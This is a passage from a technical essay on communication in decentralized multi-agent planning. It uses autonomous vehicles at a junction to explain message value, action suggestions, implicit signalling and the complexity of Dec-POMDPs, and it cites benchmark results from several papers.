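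The set of messages is $\Sigma$, and $C_\Sigma$ gives the cost of each. $\Sigma$ includes a null message, which means sending nothing and has zero cost. Each vehicle has one policy for driving and another for communicating, and both depend on its past observations and the messages it has received. In each cycle, the vehicles act, observe and then send messages. The cost can represent radio capacity, the computation needed to prepare a message, or the risk of revealing something to a competitor, such as a rival taxi fleet.

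The model does not specify which messages $\Sigma$ should contain. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that sending plain observations is as good as using any other language if the vehicles' combined observations determine the state and all messages have the same communication cost. The junction meets neither condition, because no sensor can detect a pedestrian's intentions and a lidar sweep has a far higher communication cost than an object list. When communication costs differ, a summary may be better. In Goldman and Zilberstein's example, two robots trying to meet might do well to send one coordinate instead of two, or only their distance from a known landmark.

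*Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) lets the planner choose what to reveal from everything the vehicle has stored. A common form of its communication action is a string with one bit for each private item, where 1 means "reveal" and 0 means "keep". Suppose B has four private items: its latest detection, the one before, its last steering command and its last braking command. The string 1000 reveals only the latest detection. Four items allow 16 strings, and twenty allow more than a million.

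The vehicles may also share some information automatically, as they do with position broadcasts, and the string governs only what they share beyond that. Whatever a vehicle reveals becomes common information, and so does the string itself. The planner maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{h} (r_t - \kappa_t)\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the driving reward at step $t$ and $\kappa_t$ the cost of what the vehicles chose to share. To solve this, Liu and colleagues treat $h$ steps as $2h$ steps that alternate between communicating and driving. B then chooses among 16 strings and afterwards between two driving actions, instead of among 32 pairs at once.

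They allow the choice of string to depend only on common information, because a choice based on private information can make the planning problem intractable even when other conditions are favourable. B can therefore follow the rule "reveal the latest detection, whatever it shows, when a van blocks A's view", provided that the whole group knows about the van, but not the rule "reveal the detection if it shows a pedestrian".

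### What a report about the kerb is worth

Under the earlier penalties, a single report from B about the kerb behind the van has no value, because A should brake whatever the report contains. Suppose instead that the penalty is 5 for braking and 100 for a collision. This ratio of 20 to 1 is far too low for a real pedestrian, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. A should now brake whenever its belief that someone is about to step out is above 0.05.

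Without a report, A puts the probability of a pedestrian at 0.1. Driving on would incur an average penalty of 10, so A always brakes, which incurs a penalty of 5. As before, B's sensor detects a pedestrian with probability 0.9 if there is one and 0.05 if there isn't.

| B's observation | Probability | A's new belief | A's best action | Average cost to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detected | 0.135 | 0.67 | brake | 5 |
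| Kerb clear | 0.865 | 0.012 | drive on | 1.16 |

The average cost with a report is $0.135 \times 5 + 0.865 \times 1.16$, or about 1.7. The report is therefore worth about 3.3, and B should send it if sending costs less than that. In general, the value of a message is the cost of the best action without it, minus the average cost of the best action with it:

$$V = \min_a \mathbb{E}[c(a)] - \sum_m P(m)\, \min_a \mathbb{E}[c(a) \mid m]$$

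Here $c(a)$ is the cost of action $a$, and the sum runs over the possible contents $m$ of the message. The cost of sending the message has to be in the same units as $c(a)$. For a 300-byte message, this cost is mostly channel time that other vehicles can't use, so it is close to zero on an empty road and may be substantial in a traffic jam.

The 3.3 figure is an average over what B might have observed, so it suits the kind of rule Liu and colleagues allow, in which B commits to reporting whatever it finds. B can do slightly better if it may also use its own observation to decide whether to send a report. Reporting a detection gains nothing, because A would brake anyway. Reporting a clear view gains 5 minus 1.16, or 3.84. B should therefore send only the clear reports, as long as the penalty for sending each one is less than 3.84.

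If A knows that B has a working radio and always reports a clear kerb, B's silence is evidence of a pedestrian. B can instead report only when it detects a pedestrian, and A drives on if it hears nothing. A gets the same information, but B sends a message in 13.5 per cent of cases instead of 86.5 per cent.

The two conventions differ when messages get lost. If 5 per cent fail to arrive, A's average cost is 1.84 when silence means "stop" and 2.09 when silence means "go", because a lost detection then sends A past the van at full speed. Reporting only detections still gives a lower total cost once the cost per message exceeds about 0.34. But if B has no radio, A's average cost is 10 when it takes silence to mean "go", twice the cost of braking. With real penalties for hitting a pedestrian, silence should mean "stop".

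A second report is worth less than the first. Suppose C has an equally good and independent view and has already reported. If C reported a detection, A will brake whatever B reports, since even a clear report from B leaves A's belief at 0.17. If C reported a clear kerb, B's report is worth another 0.74. On average, the second report is worth 0.64, about a fifth as much as the first. If sending a message carries a penalty of 1, exactly one of B and C should send. They need a rule to decide which one, so choosing messages is itself a coordination problem.

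### Asking for a report

A knows exactly where its own view of the kerb ends and B may not, so it can make sense for A to request a report on a particular patch of road. A doesn't yet know what B has observed, so it should use the average value of 3.3, which has to outweigh the request, the reply and the time the exchange takes.

Whether A should ask B depends heavily on A's prior belief. If that belief is below about 0.003, A will drive on even if B reports a detection, and if it is above 0.33, A will brake even if B reports no detection. In both cases the request has no value because the answer can't change what A does. The request's value peaks at about 4 when A's belief is 0.05, the point at which braking and driving on are equally good.

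Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman's method uses only the probability of a wrong choice to determine whether to ask. The calculation above also includes how bad the wrong choice would be, which matters when one kind of mistake causes a short delay and the other causes a collision.

### Rules for deciding when to send

The value of a message is easy to calculate at the junction because A makes only one decision. In a longer problem, a message affects every later action. Pynadath and Tambe calculate this value for a team that has finished a joint task when only one member knows it. For example, A and B might be holding back for an ambulance that only B has seen pass.

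A method by Jennings, from 1995, has B announce this as soon as B is certain. STEAM, a later system by Tambe, first compares costs and sends the message if

$$\tau \cdot C_{mt} > C_c$$

where $\tau$ is the probability that some teammates haven't noticed, $C_{mt}$ is the cost of their carrying on needlessly and $C_c$ is the cost of the message. If there is a 0.3 chance that A hasn't noticed and needless waiting costs 4, B should send if the message costs less than 1.2.

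Pynadath and Tambe derive a more exact test. They compare the team's reward if B sends the message now with its reward if B never sends it, averaging over every history that could have led to the present situation and every future that could follow. B should send the message if the average gain is at least as large as the penalty for sending it. By this test, STEAM sends too many messages in a significant range of problems. But the test takes time that grows like $(|S| \cdot |\Omega|)^h$, where $|\Omega|$ is the number of joint observations. With 100 states, 8 joint observations and ten steps, that is about $10^{29}$ operations to decide on one message. And because the test compares sending now only with never sending, it may lead B to send a message that would be better sent a moment later.

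In *Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams*, Roth (2007) leaves the decision to communicate until the vehicles are driving. Engineers first compute a joint policy as if communication were free. On the road, each vehicle tracks the joint beliefs the team might hold and uses them to decide whether it needs to communicate. To decide what to send, it compares the action the team would choose if it had this vehicle's whole observation history with the action the team would choose without it. It then picks, one at a time, the observations that give the strongest evidence that the first action is better. B might have stored twenty camera detections but need to send only the latest one.

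Another approach is to plan the moments of contact in advance. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2008) describes a method in which each agent follows its own plan until one of them starts an exchange. Both then reveal their observations, the team incurs one penalty, and each agent receives a new plan based on the full state. If engineers supply the separate plans, an efficient algorithm can compute when to communicate. The method assumes that the pooled observations determine the state and that neither agent's movements affect the other's. It might suit two delivery vans working opposite ends of a town, but it doesn't suit two cars at a junction, where the position of one limits where the other can go.

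### Messages without a fixed meaning

In the model of Spaan and colleagues, a message starts as an arbitrary symbol with no meaning assigned in advance. Its meaning is the set of situations in which the sender's policy sends it. A receiver that knows the policy can infer from the symbol which beliefs the sender might hold, but it learns nothing if the sender chooses symbols at random.

They tested this on two small problems. In the first, two agents receive a reward of 10 for meeting at the right one of two places and a penalty of 10 for meeting at the wrong one. An agent can learn which place is right by making a detour, which carries a penalty of 2. One agent always made the detour, but it told the other what it had learned only if the penalty for sending a message was 2 or less. When the penalty was higher, the other agent went to one of the places, and the informed agent joined it if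 that place was the right one.

The second problem was a game of tag on a grid of nine cells, in which two robots had to reach a stationary opponent and tag it together. When the penalty for sending a message was small, a robot sent one as soon as it found the opponent. The other robot knew its teammate's search route and could work out the opponent's cell from when the message arrived, so the message didn't need to contain a position. When the penalty for a message was at least half that for a move, the robots sent none, and whichever found the opponent waited there for the other.

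Agents have no reason to send a symbol that their teammates can't use, or to learn one that they never receive. Spaan and colleagues got around this by starting with agents that sent their latest observation at every step. Once the receivers had adapted, the researchers began to remove the messages that weren't worth sending. Their model assumes that the agents' movements don't affect each other, so it leaves out the main difficulty of driving through a junction.

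### Driving that informs

B can also inform A by the way it drives. Goldman and Zilberstein call this *indirect communication*, in which one agent's action changes what another observes and the observation works as a message. They note that an action can also change the environment or gather information. When B edges forward into the junction, it may do all three by taking up road space, getting a better view past the van, and showing A that it means to turn.

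Radio messages fit into the same framework. Goldman and Zilberstein show that when the pooled observations determine the state, a planner can turn a problem with messages into one without them. It adds one bit to the state to mark a communication phase, during which an agent's action affects only what the other agent observes. Pynadath and Tambe separate messages from physical actions to study the effects of each, but they concede that the distinction is sometimes unclear in practice.

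The way a car drives can replace a message, but it is less useful the more often the car slows for unrelated reasons. Suppose B is coming towards A instead of waiting to turn, and it slows down whenever its sensor detects a pedestrian. If B never slows for any other reason, A learns as much as it would from a radio report, and the information is again worth 3.3. If B also slows in 30 per cent of the cases in which it detects nothing, perhaps because it is looking for a parking space, A's belief that a pedestrian is present after seeing B slow down is 0.24 instead of 0.67, and the value falls to 2.3. If B slows in 80 per cent of those cases, the value is only 0.7.

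A brakes whenever B slows down, so A benefits only when B keeps its speed. The more often B slows for unrelated reasons, the less often that happens, and the value falls in direct proportion. B keeping its speed is also good evidence that the kerb is clear only if A knows that B would have slowed for a pedestrian. An inattentive human driver might not slow down for one.

Driving can therefore replace a message when A has a clear view of B, the information amounts to a yes or no, and B has few other reasons for moving that way. Slowing early to let someone else go first often meets these conditions. Unlike a radio message, human drivers, cyclists and vehicles without radios can understand this signal too. But it delays B and takes a while to become visible. Under gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, B's speed drops by only 3.6 km/h in the first half second.

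Edging forward is more ambiguous. B might do it to turn, having seen that the kerb is clear, or to get a better view because it can't see the kerb. A should draw opposite conclusions about the pedestrian in these two cases. A mistake is also harder to undo than with a message, because B is already partway into A's lane by the time A has misunderstood. A short radio message sent with the movement would resolve the ambiguity with little overhead.

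Agents can sometimes coordinate without sending each other messages or signals. Goldman and Zilberstein's robots could agree beforehand to meet in one place if the sun shines and in another if it doesn't. Traffic lights work the same way, because every vehicle sees a light that none of them controls and knows how the others will respond.

### Suggesting a joint action

B can also send only its conclusion about what everyone should do, without its observation. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems such as TCAS already do something similar when they exchange advisories like "do not descend", which restrict what the other aircraft may do without sharing what either has observed. In work presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Asmar and Kochenderfer use such *action suggestions* to recover the sender's belief.

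Suppose A knows B's policy, which assigns a best joint action to every belief B might hold. When B suggests a joint action, A can rule out every belief under which B's policy would have chosen a different one. If $\hat{\mathcal{B}}_j$ is the set of beliefs that vehicle $j$ might hold, $\pi_j$ its policy and $\sigma_j$ its suggestion, the pruning rule is

$$\hat{\mathcal{B}}_j \leftarrow \{\, b \in \hat{\mathcal{B}}_j : \pi_j(b) = \sigma_j \,\}$$

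Solvers often store a policy as a set $\Gamma$ of *alpha vectors*. Each vector belongs to an action and lists the expected reward in every state if the vehicle starts with that action and follows a particular plan afterwards. The value of a vector $\alpha$ at belief $b$ is the weighted average $\alpha \cdot b$, and the policy picks the action whose vector has the highest value. A suggestion $a$ is therefore compatible with $b$ if some vector for $a$ does at least as well as all the others:

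$$\max_{\alpha \in \Gamma_a} \alpha \cdot b \;\ge\; \max_{\alpha \in \Gamma} \alpha \cdot b$$

where $\Gamma_a$ contains the vectors for $a$. At the junction, let "A continues, B waits" have the vector $(-100, 0)$, for a pedestrian and no pedestrian, and let "A stops, B turns" have $(-5, -5)$. The first is best when the probability of a pedestrian is below 0.05. After one observation, B's belief is either 0.67 or 0.012. If B suggests "A continues, B waits", A can rule out 0.67 and infer that B had a clear view. With eight joint actions to choose from, a suggestion takes three bits before the signature, and here it is as informative as the observation itself.

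Asmar and Kochenderfer's algorithm is called MCAS, for Multiagent Control via Action Suggestions. Before the vehicles set off, engineers compute $n + 1$ policies. One is for each vehicle, on the assumption that it controls the whole group but has only its own observations. The last is for the group with all observations pooled. On the road, one vehicle acts as coordinator, and each step goes as follows:

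1. Every other vehicle sends the coordinator the joint action that is best according to its own belief and policy.
2. The coordinator removes all beliefs that don't fit the suggestions. If more than a fixed number remain for some vehicle, it merges the most similar ones.
3. It combines the remaining beliefs with its own, by multiplying and rescaling them (conflation), to get a set of candidate joint beliefs. It keeps the candidate that the most paths lead to and breaks ties at random.
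4. It looks up the best joint action for that belief in the pooled policy and broadcasts it, and all vehicles carry it out.
5. It extends each remaining belief by every observation the other vehicle might now make, and merges beliefs that are almost identical.

The vehicles don't need the coordinator if they all receive every suggestion, because each can then run the same steps itself. However, if several joint beliefs remain, the vehicles may settle on different ones.

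Pruning works badly when one action suits very different beliefs. Suppose B detects a pedestrian and suggests "A stops, B turns", from which A infers that B's belief is 0.67. B then makes a second, independent observation. Another detection would raise its belief to 0.97 and a clear view would lower it to 0.17. Both are above 0.05, so B repeats its suggestion either way and A can't tell which it saw. C then gets its first view of the kerb and finds it clear. The pooled probability of a pedestrian is now 0.79 if B's second observation was a detection, in which case A should stop, but 0.02 if it was a clear view, in which case A should go.

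The probability averaged over both possibilities is 0.17, so A should stop. But the algorithm selects only one candidate, and here the two are tied. Even if it combined the evidence correctly, it would choose between them at random and send A on half the time. Going on carries an average penalty of 17, compared with 5 for stopping. Asmar and Kochenderfer call choosing by count a heuristic and suggest minimizing regret across all the candidates instead.

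### How well suggestions work on benchmark problems

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the algorithm on standard problems for small teams, running each one 2,000 times. In Dec-Tiger, agents open one of two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and can listen for noisy clues first. In Mars Rover, rovers divide up experiments at several sites. In box pushing, two robots move boxes, and the largest box takes both robots to move. In the noisy version, their observations are right only half the time. In Meet 27, two robots try to find each other on a grid of 27 cells.

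| Problem | All observations shared | Action suggestions | One agent controls all from its own view | Messages ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger, two agents | 59.5 | 58.5 | 34.3 | −68.1 |
| Noisy box pushing | 204.3 | 199.8 | 178.8 | 138.5 |
| Meet 27 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mars Rover, uniform start, two agents | 23.9 | 19.8 | 16.4 | 15.3 |
| Mars Rover, uniform start, three agents | 25.2 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 16.6 |

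The numbers are average rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The fourth column is the fairest baseline, since a leader that gives orders without receiving any information also needs a channel. In Dec-Tiger, suggestions recover 96 per cent of the difference between such a leader and full sharing. In noisy box pushing they recover 82 per cent, and in the two-agent Mars Rover problem only 45 per cent. ("Uniform start" means that the team initially considers every state equally likely.)

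The number of possible beliefs doesn't explain this pattern. The algorithm kept at most 200 per agent, and in noisy box pushing the set exceeded that cap in 87.8 per cent of runs, yet the team lost little of the benefit. In Mars Rover the set never grew beyond about two beliefs, but the team lost more than half of the benefit. Even two beliefs can hurt performance if each has a different best joint action and the algorithm picks the wrong one, as at the junction.

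A slightly longer message fixes most of this. In a variant of the algorithm, each agent sends the index of the alpha vector behind its suggestion. Several vectors can belong to the same action, so the index narrows down the sender's belief more than the action alone would. This raised the two-agent Mars Rover result from 19.8 to 23.9, the same as full sharing, and the Meet 27 result from 1.6 to 2.0. The results support a limited form of premise 2, in which a few bits per step can replace complete reports if they separate the beliefs that call for different joint actions.

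None of these benchmarks is a driving problem. The largest team had four agents, and each agent had only a few possible actions and observations. Asmar and Kochenderfer found that in several of the original problems, a leader with only its own observations did about as well as a team that shared everything, so they changed the problems to make the agents' separate observations matter more. How often a junction resembles the changed versions is an open question. The online part of the algorithm ran easily on a laptop, but computing the policies beforehand was hard even for teams this small.

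The method also assumes that agents can send messages without penalty, that messages always arrive intact, that all agents start from the same belief, and that each knows the others' policies exactly. A fleet from a single manufacturer could come close to meeting the last two conditions, but cars from competing manufacturers could do so only if the companies published their policies and updated them with every software release.

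If A has a wrong model of B's policy, it can infer the opposite of what B observed from a suggestion. Suppose B's manufacturer has set the threshold for stopping A at 0.2, while A assumes 0.05. B first has a clear view of the kerb and then detects a pedestrian, which puts its belief at 0.17. This is below B's threshold, so B suggests "A continues, B waits". A expects that B would have suggested stopping at 0.17, so it rules that belief out. The only belief left is 0.001, which B would hold after two clear views, so A concludes that the kerb is almost certainly empty just after B has detected someone there. A plain detection report would have avoided this, because its meaning depends on B's sensor and not on the penalties in B's policy.

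## What sharing does to the difficulty of planning

According to premise 3, vehicles that have shared their private beliefs face a single-agent problem. This is true by definition if they share everything instantly and with no penalty for communicating. Real vehicles share only some of their observations, with a delay, over links that sometimes fail. Whether planning then gets easier depends on what arrives in time and how informative it is.

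### Two vehicles are enough

Bernstein and colleagues proved that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete for any fixed number of two or more agents, even when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, which grows like $2^{2^m}$, whereas exponential time is enough for a single-agent POMDP.

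The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of certain types can fill a square grid so that all neighbours match and a particular type lies in the top left corner. In the planning problem, two cells of the grid are picked at random, one for each of two agents. Each agent observes only the coordinates of its own cell and names a tile type for it. The team receives 0 if the two answers could belong to the same correct tiling, and −1 if not.

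Neither agent knows the other's cell, so each needs a rule that assigns a tile to every cell, and the two rules have to agree everywhere. The agents can therefore get an expected reward of 0 only if the whole grid has a correct tiling. The coordinates arrive one bit at a time, so a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells takes only 40 steps, but each agent's policy has to cover more than a million cells.

If the agents could tell each other their coordinates, they wouldn't have to solve the puzzle. They would know both cells and could choose two tiles that fit together, without making that choice consistent with the rest of the grid. All the difficulty in this construction comes from private information, which supports premises 1 and 3.

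### What complete sharing changes

With complete sharing, the team's planning problem becomes an MPOMDP. For a fixed number of vehicles, this is as hard as an ordinary POMDP, which is PSPACE-complete for the same range of horizons. No one has found a polynomial-time algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem, and most theorists doubt that one exists. Sharing therefore changes such an algorithm from impossible to unlikely. Even this improvement is unproven, because no one has proved that PSPACE and NEXP are different classes.

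Sharing helps more if the vehicles' combined observations reveal the whole state. Bernstein and colleagues prove that planning in this case is still NEXP-complete for three or more agents that can't share. With sharing, the problem becomes a fully observed Markov decision process, which a planner can solve in polynomial time. Premise 3 is then sufficient for the argument. A container port where every vehicle carries a transmitter and no one walks might come close to this case. The junction with the van doesn't, because no sensor there can detect a pedestrian's intentions.

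### When messages cost something

Goldman and Zilberstein find that adding communication doesn't change the worst-case complexity of any class of problems they study. The general problem with a penalty for sending messages is therefore NEXP-complete, like the problem without messages. This is compatible with the drop to PSPACE when sharing has no penalty, because the general problem includes cases where the penalty for a message exceeds its benefit.

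In the tiling problem, any penalty for sending a message, however small, keeps the problem hard. The question is whether the team can reach an expected reward of 0, and a single message with a penalty of 0.001 would make that impossible, so the agents have to solve the puzzle without communicating. But if the team can accept an expected reward of −0.01, and the penalty for sending the coordinates is less than 0.01, the agents can send them instead of solving the puzzle. A small penalty therefore leaves the best plan hard to find but can make a nearly optimal one easy to find. With a large penalty, approximation doesn't help in the worst case, because approximating the best joint policy is as hard as finding it, according to a 2003 result by Rabinovich and colleagues that Goldman and Zilberstein cite.

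Independence between the vehicles reduces the complexity more reliably. Transitions are *independent* if the state splits into one part per vehicle and each part changes only with that vehicle's own actions:

$$P(s_1' \mid s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2, s_2') = P(s_1' \mid s_1, a_1)$$

Observations are independent if each vehicle's sensors respond only to its own part of the state and its own actions. If transitions are also independent and the combined observations determine the state, the problem is NP-complete. Each vehicle then observes its own part of the state exactly and can ignore its history. Its policy is a short table that gives an action for each local state and time, which a computer can check in polynomial time. The vehicles may still share a reward that depends on what both do.

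In Goldman and Zilberstein's example of two robots trying to meet, independence fails if both push the same obstacle from opposite sides, or if one robot's torch changes what the other can see. It fails in similar ways in traffic, where a lorry that pulls forward can block one car's lane and another's view.

### A coordinator with only the common information

Vehicles may also share information with a delay, which falls between complete sharing and none. Liu and Zhang give the example of self-driving cars from one company that inform each other about road conditions, possibly some time after observing them. Suppose A, B and C belong to such a fleet and each report arrives one step late. All observations and actions up to the previous step are then common information, and only each car's latest observation is private.

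Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis developed a method for such cases in 2013. It introduces an imaginary coordinator that has only the common information. The best action for B depends on B's latest observation, which the coordinator doesn't have, so the coordinator gives B a *prescription*, a rule that assigns an action to each piece of private information B might have, such as "turn if your latest view of the kerb is clear, otherwise wait". B then applies the rule to its own observation. Each car can run the coordinator's calculation itself, because they all have the common information.

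The team now has a single decision-maker whose actions are prescriptions. The planner starts at the last step, finds good prescriptions for each possible common history, and works backwards. With two actions and three possible private observations, a car has $2^3 = 8$ possible rules, and with twenty observations it has more than a million. Liu and Zhang avoid listing them by allowing randomized rules, which assign each action a probability for each private observation. With three observations, such a rule takes only $2 \times 3 = 6$ numbers. If the other cars' rules stay fixed, the expected reward is linear in these numbers, which makes it possible to compute an equilibrium in polynomial time.

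The planner can work backwards only if the coordinator's belief about the state and the private information doesn't depend on earlier policies, which the planner hasn't chosen yet. This condition fails if A has to infer from B's slowing down that there is a pedestrian, because that inference depends on B's policy. The condition holds when information is shared with a one-step delay, because by the next step A has the observation on which B acted, and B's action reveals nothing more.

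Liu and Zhang cover five sharing patterns that meet this condition:

| Pattern | What stays private | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | nothing | vehicles with a fast, reliable link |
| One-step delay | each vehicle's latest observation | the fleet above |
| One-way delay, two vehicles | one vehicle's latest observation | A's reports reach B at once, B's reach A one step late |
| One vehicle controls the state | the other's last $d$ observations | A drives past a parked car that reports with a delay |
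| No vehicle affects the state | each vehicle's last $d$ observations | vehicles that react to changing weather |

### Why sharing is not enough by itself

A team also needs informative sensors. Liu and Zhang's Proposition 1 states that, in games with one shared goal or two directly opposed ones, computing an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard if the game has only a favourable sharing pattern or only informative joint observations. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

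Vehicles that share everything but have poor sensors still face a general POMDP. Perfect combined observations are also not enough if the vehicles can't share them. For example, if vehicle B observes the whole state perfectly but can't send messages or affect the traffic, vehicle A still has to plan with its own poor sensors.

Theorem 1 gives the running time of the coordinator method. Let $N_t$ be the number of possible common histories at step $t$, and $M_t$ the number of possible combinations of private information. If the information evolves by fixed rules, the belief doesn't depend on earlier policies, and the planner has access to that belief, the method finds an equilibrium to within $\varepsilon$ in time

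$$\max_t N_t \cdot \mathrm{poly}\left(|S|, |\mathcal{A}|, M_t, h, \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of joint actions and "poly" stands for some polynomial. Under the fixed rules, the common information never shrinks. Each addition to it depends only on the previous private information, the latest actions and the new observations. A vehicle updates its private information from its own action and observation.

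Unfortunately, $N_t$ and $M_t$ can't both be small. Lemma 1 states that if every vehicle remembers all its own observations and actions, then

$$N_t M_t \ge \left(|\mathcal{A}|\,|\Omega|\right)^{t-1}$$

If two vehicles each have two actions and two observations, there are 4 joint actions and 4 joint observations, or 16 action-observation pairs. By step 10, after five seconds of driving, there are at least $16^9$ histories, or about 69 billion. With three such vehicles, there are at least $64^9$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$. Sharing moves histories from the private count to the common count but doesn't reduce the product of the two. Premise 3 can therefore be true while the resulting single-agent problem remains far too large to solve exactly.

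### Forgetting old reports

The number of histories drops sharply if the coordinator keeps only the last $L$ steps. It starts from a uniform belief, in which all states are equally likely, and updates it with the recent actions and observations. This works well if the observations are informative enough to correct the wrong starting belief. The formal condition is *$\gamma$-observability*. For any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

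$$\left\| \mathbb{O}^{\top} b - \mathbb{O}^{\top} b' \right\|_1 \ge \gamma \left\| b - b' \right\|_1$$

Here $\mathbb{O}^{\top} b$ gives the probability of each joint observation if the state has distribution $b$, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. The condition requires that different beliefs lead to noticeably different predictions of what the vehicles will observe together. It can hold even if one vehicle sees nothing useful, as long as others do.

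For B's sensor at the kerb, $\gamma$ is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, $0.9 - 0.05 = 0.85$. An equally good, independent view from C raises $\gamma$ to 0.89. But if the state includes the pedestrian's intentions, and someone who is about to cross looks exactly like someone who isn't, $\gamma$ is zero.

Under $\gamma$-observability the effect of the wrong starting belief fades exponentially, on average over the histories that occur. Liu and Zhang show that it is enough to remember a number of steps proportional to $\gamma^{-4} \log(|S|h/\varepsilon)$. For full sharing, one-step delays and one-way delays, the planning time is then

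$$\left(|\mathcal{A}|\,|\Omega|\right)^{k \gamma^{-4} \log(|S| h / \varepsilon)}$$

where $k$ is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. For the two patterns with a delay of $d$ steps, the exponent becomes $k\left(\gamma^{-4} \log(|S|h/\varepsilon) + d\right)$, and $d$ may grow like a power of $\log h$. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the planner must know the model. If it doesn't, it can learn an equilibrium from a similarly bounded number of trial runs.

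This running time is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning it grows like $m$ to the power of a polynomial in $\log m$. For a problem of size $m = 1{,}000$, $m^3$ is a billion, $m^{\log_2 m}$ is about $10^{30}$, and $2^m$ is about $10^{301}$. A quasi-polynomial algorithm can therefore be much faster than an exponential one and still be too slow to use in a car.

A ten-minute drive with two decisions a second has 1,200 steps. Take two vehicles with the 16 pairs above, two states (pedestrian or none), $\gamma = 0.85$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, and assume that $k = 1$. The coordinator has to remember 33 steps, or about 16 seconds, which reduces the number of histories from roughly $10^{1444}$ to $10^{40}$. If $\gamma$ is only 0.1, perhaps because a pedestrian's posture only weakly indicates their intentions, the required memory grows to almost 24 hours. That is longer than the drive, so forgetting doesn't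 reduce the number of histories.

The bound on the total expected reward is meaningful for safety only if $\varepsilon$ is very small, because of the scale of the rewards. If the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.0001 for a needless stop, as in the earlier example, a plan with an error of 0.01 could lose as much expected reward as 100 needless stops. Even when the bound holds, the error can be much larger than average in rare situations, which are often the dangerous ones.

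### A stable plan may be a poor one

Under all five patterns, the quasi-polynomial bound guarantees only an equilibrium. Suppose A and B share a reward of 1 if A continues and B waits, 3 if A stops and B turns, 0 if both stop, and −100 if both go. "A continues, B waits" is an equilibrium because neither vehicle can increase the reward by changing only its own action, but the reward would rise to 3 if both changed.

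Finding the best joint prescription, and not just one that no single vehicle can improve, is NP-hard even for two vehicles and a single step. Liu and Zhang identify structures that avoid this difficulty. With full sharing, there are no private observations to coordinate. With a one-way delay, B has all of A's information plus its own latest observation, so the planner can handle the vehicles one after the other. The patterns in which one vehicle or none affects the state also work if the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on the state and one vehicle's action. A separate theorem shows that in all these cases the planner can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best joint policy in quasi-polynomial time.

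The fleet with a one-step delay is the exception. Its plan is guaranteed to be the best one only if each car has its own part of the state, with independent transitions and observations, and the reward is a sum of separate terms for each car. Cars that meet at a junction don't satisfy these conditions, so their plan is guaranteed to be stable but isn't guaranteed to be the best one.

Liu and Zhang also tested their learning algorithm against two older methods based on common information. On Dec-Tiger with seven steps, it scored 37.7, while the older methods scored −8.0 and −13.9. The margins in box pushing were much smaller, and with three steps one of the older methods scored slightly higher, 64.2 to 62.8. The algorithm can therefore run in practice, at least on problems with few states.

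### Which messages keep the problem manageable

If vehicles can also choose what to share, as in the model of Liu and colleagues, the difficulty of planning depends on what they share automatically. An information structure is *quasi-classical* if, whenever one vehicle's action affects another, the second vehicle also has the information the first one acted on. For example, if B edges forward and this affects A half a second later, B's observations must have reached A by then. A one-step delay in sharing meets this requirement, but a two-step delay breaks it and makes the structure *non-classical*.

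Liu and colleagues assume $\gamma$-observability and prove that the problem can still be hard if any one of four further conditions fails:

| Condition | Difficulty if it fails |
|---|---|
| Automatic sharing is quasi-classical | PSPACE-hard |
| The choice of what to send depends only on common information | NP-hard |
| Vehicles neither store nor share actions that don't affect the state | NP-hard |
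| Without any one vehicle, the others' combined observations still distinguish any two beliefs | PSPACE-hard |

The PSPACE results apply even to approximate solutions with a small enough error. For non-classical structures, the reason is that messages may carry too high a penalty to ever be worth sending, so the vehicles have only what they share automatically. Without the condition on the choice of message, B could decide what to send based on its private observation. That decision would itself be a signal, and the planner would have to coordinate the meanings of such signals across all vehicles.

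The last condition fails when A has most to gain from B's report. If only B can see behind the van, the other vehicles can't tell a pedestrian from an empty kerb without B's observation. The condition could hold if C can also see the kerb, but a second report is less useful. The general guarantee no longer covers junctions where the condition fails, though the hardness result doesn't imply that every such junction is difficult.

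If all the conditions hold, and the planner can find the best joint prescription for a single step in polynomial time, it can find a nearly optimal policy for both driving and sending in quasi-polynomial time. This result covers several standard patterns of automatic sharing, including the one-step delay.

Liu and colleagues tested their algorithm on Dec-Tiger and on a nine-cell grid problem. The agents always shared everything with a one-step delay, and could share items sooner for a penalty. The table gives the average total reward after subtracting these penalties, over 20 runs with different random seeds.

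| Problem and number of steps | Delayed sharing only | Price 0.1 per item | Price 0.05 | Price 0.01 | Full sharing, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger, 4 | 1.32 | 1.33 | 1.44 | 1.54 | 1.57 |
| Dec-Tiger, 10 | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| Grid, 4 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Grid, 6 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Grid, 8 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Grid, 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

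In Dec-Tiger, lowering the penalty for sending messages always led to higher rewards. On the grid, however, complete sharing with no penalty did worse than delayed sharing alone at eight and ten steps. More information can't lower the reward of the best policy, since agents can ignore it, so the learning algorithm must have failed to find a good one. A likely reason is that full sharing gives the algorithm many more common histories to learn about. If so, adding a communication channel can raise the best possible reward but also make it harder to find a good policy.

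### Links that fail at random

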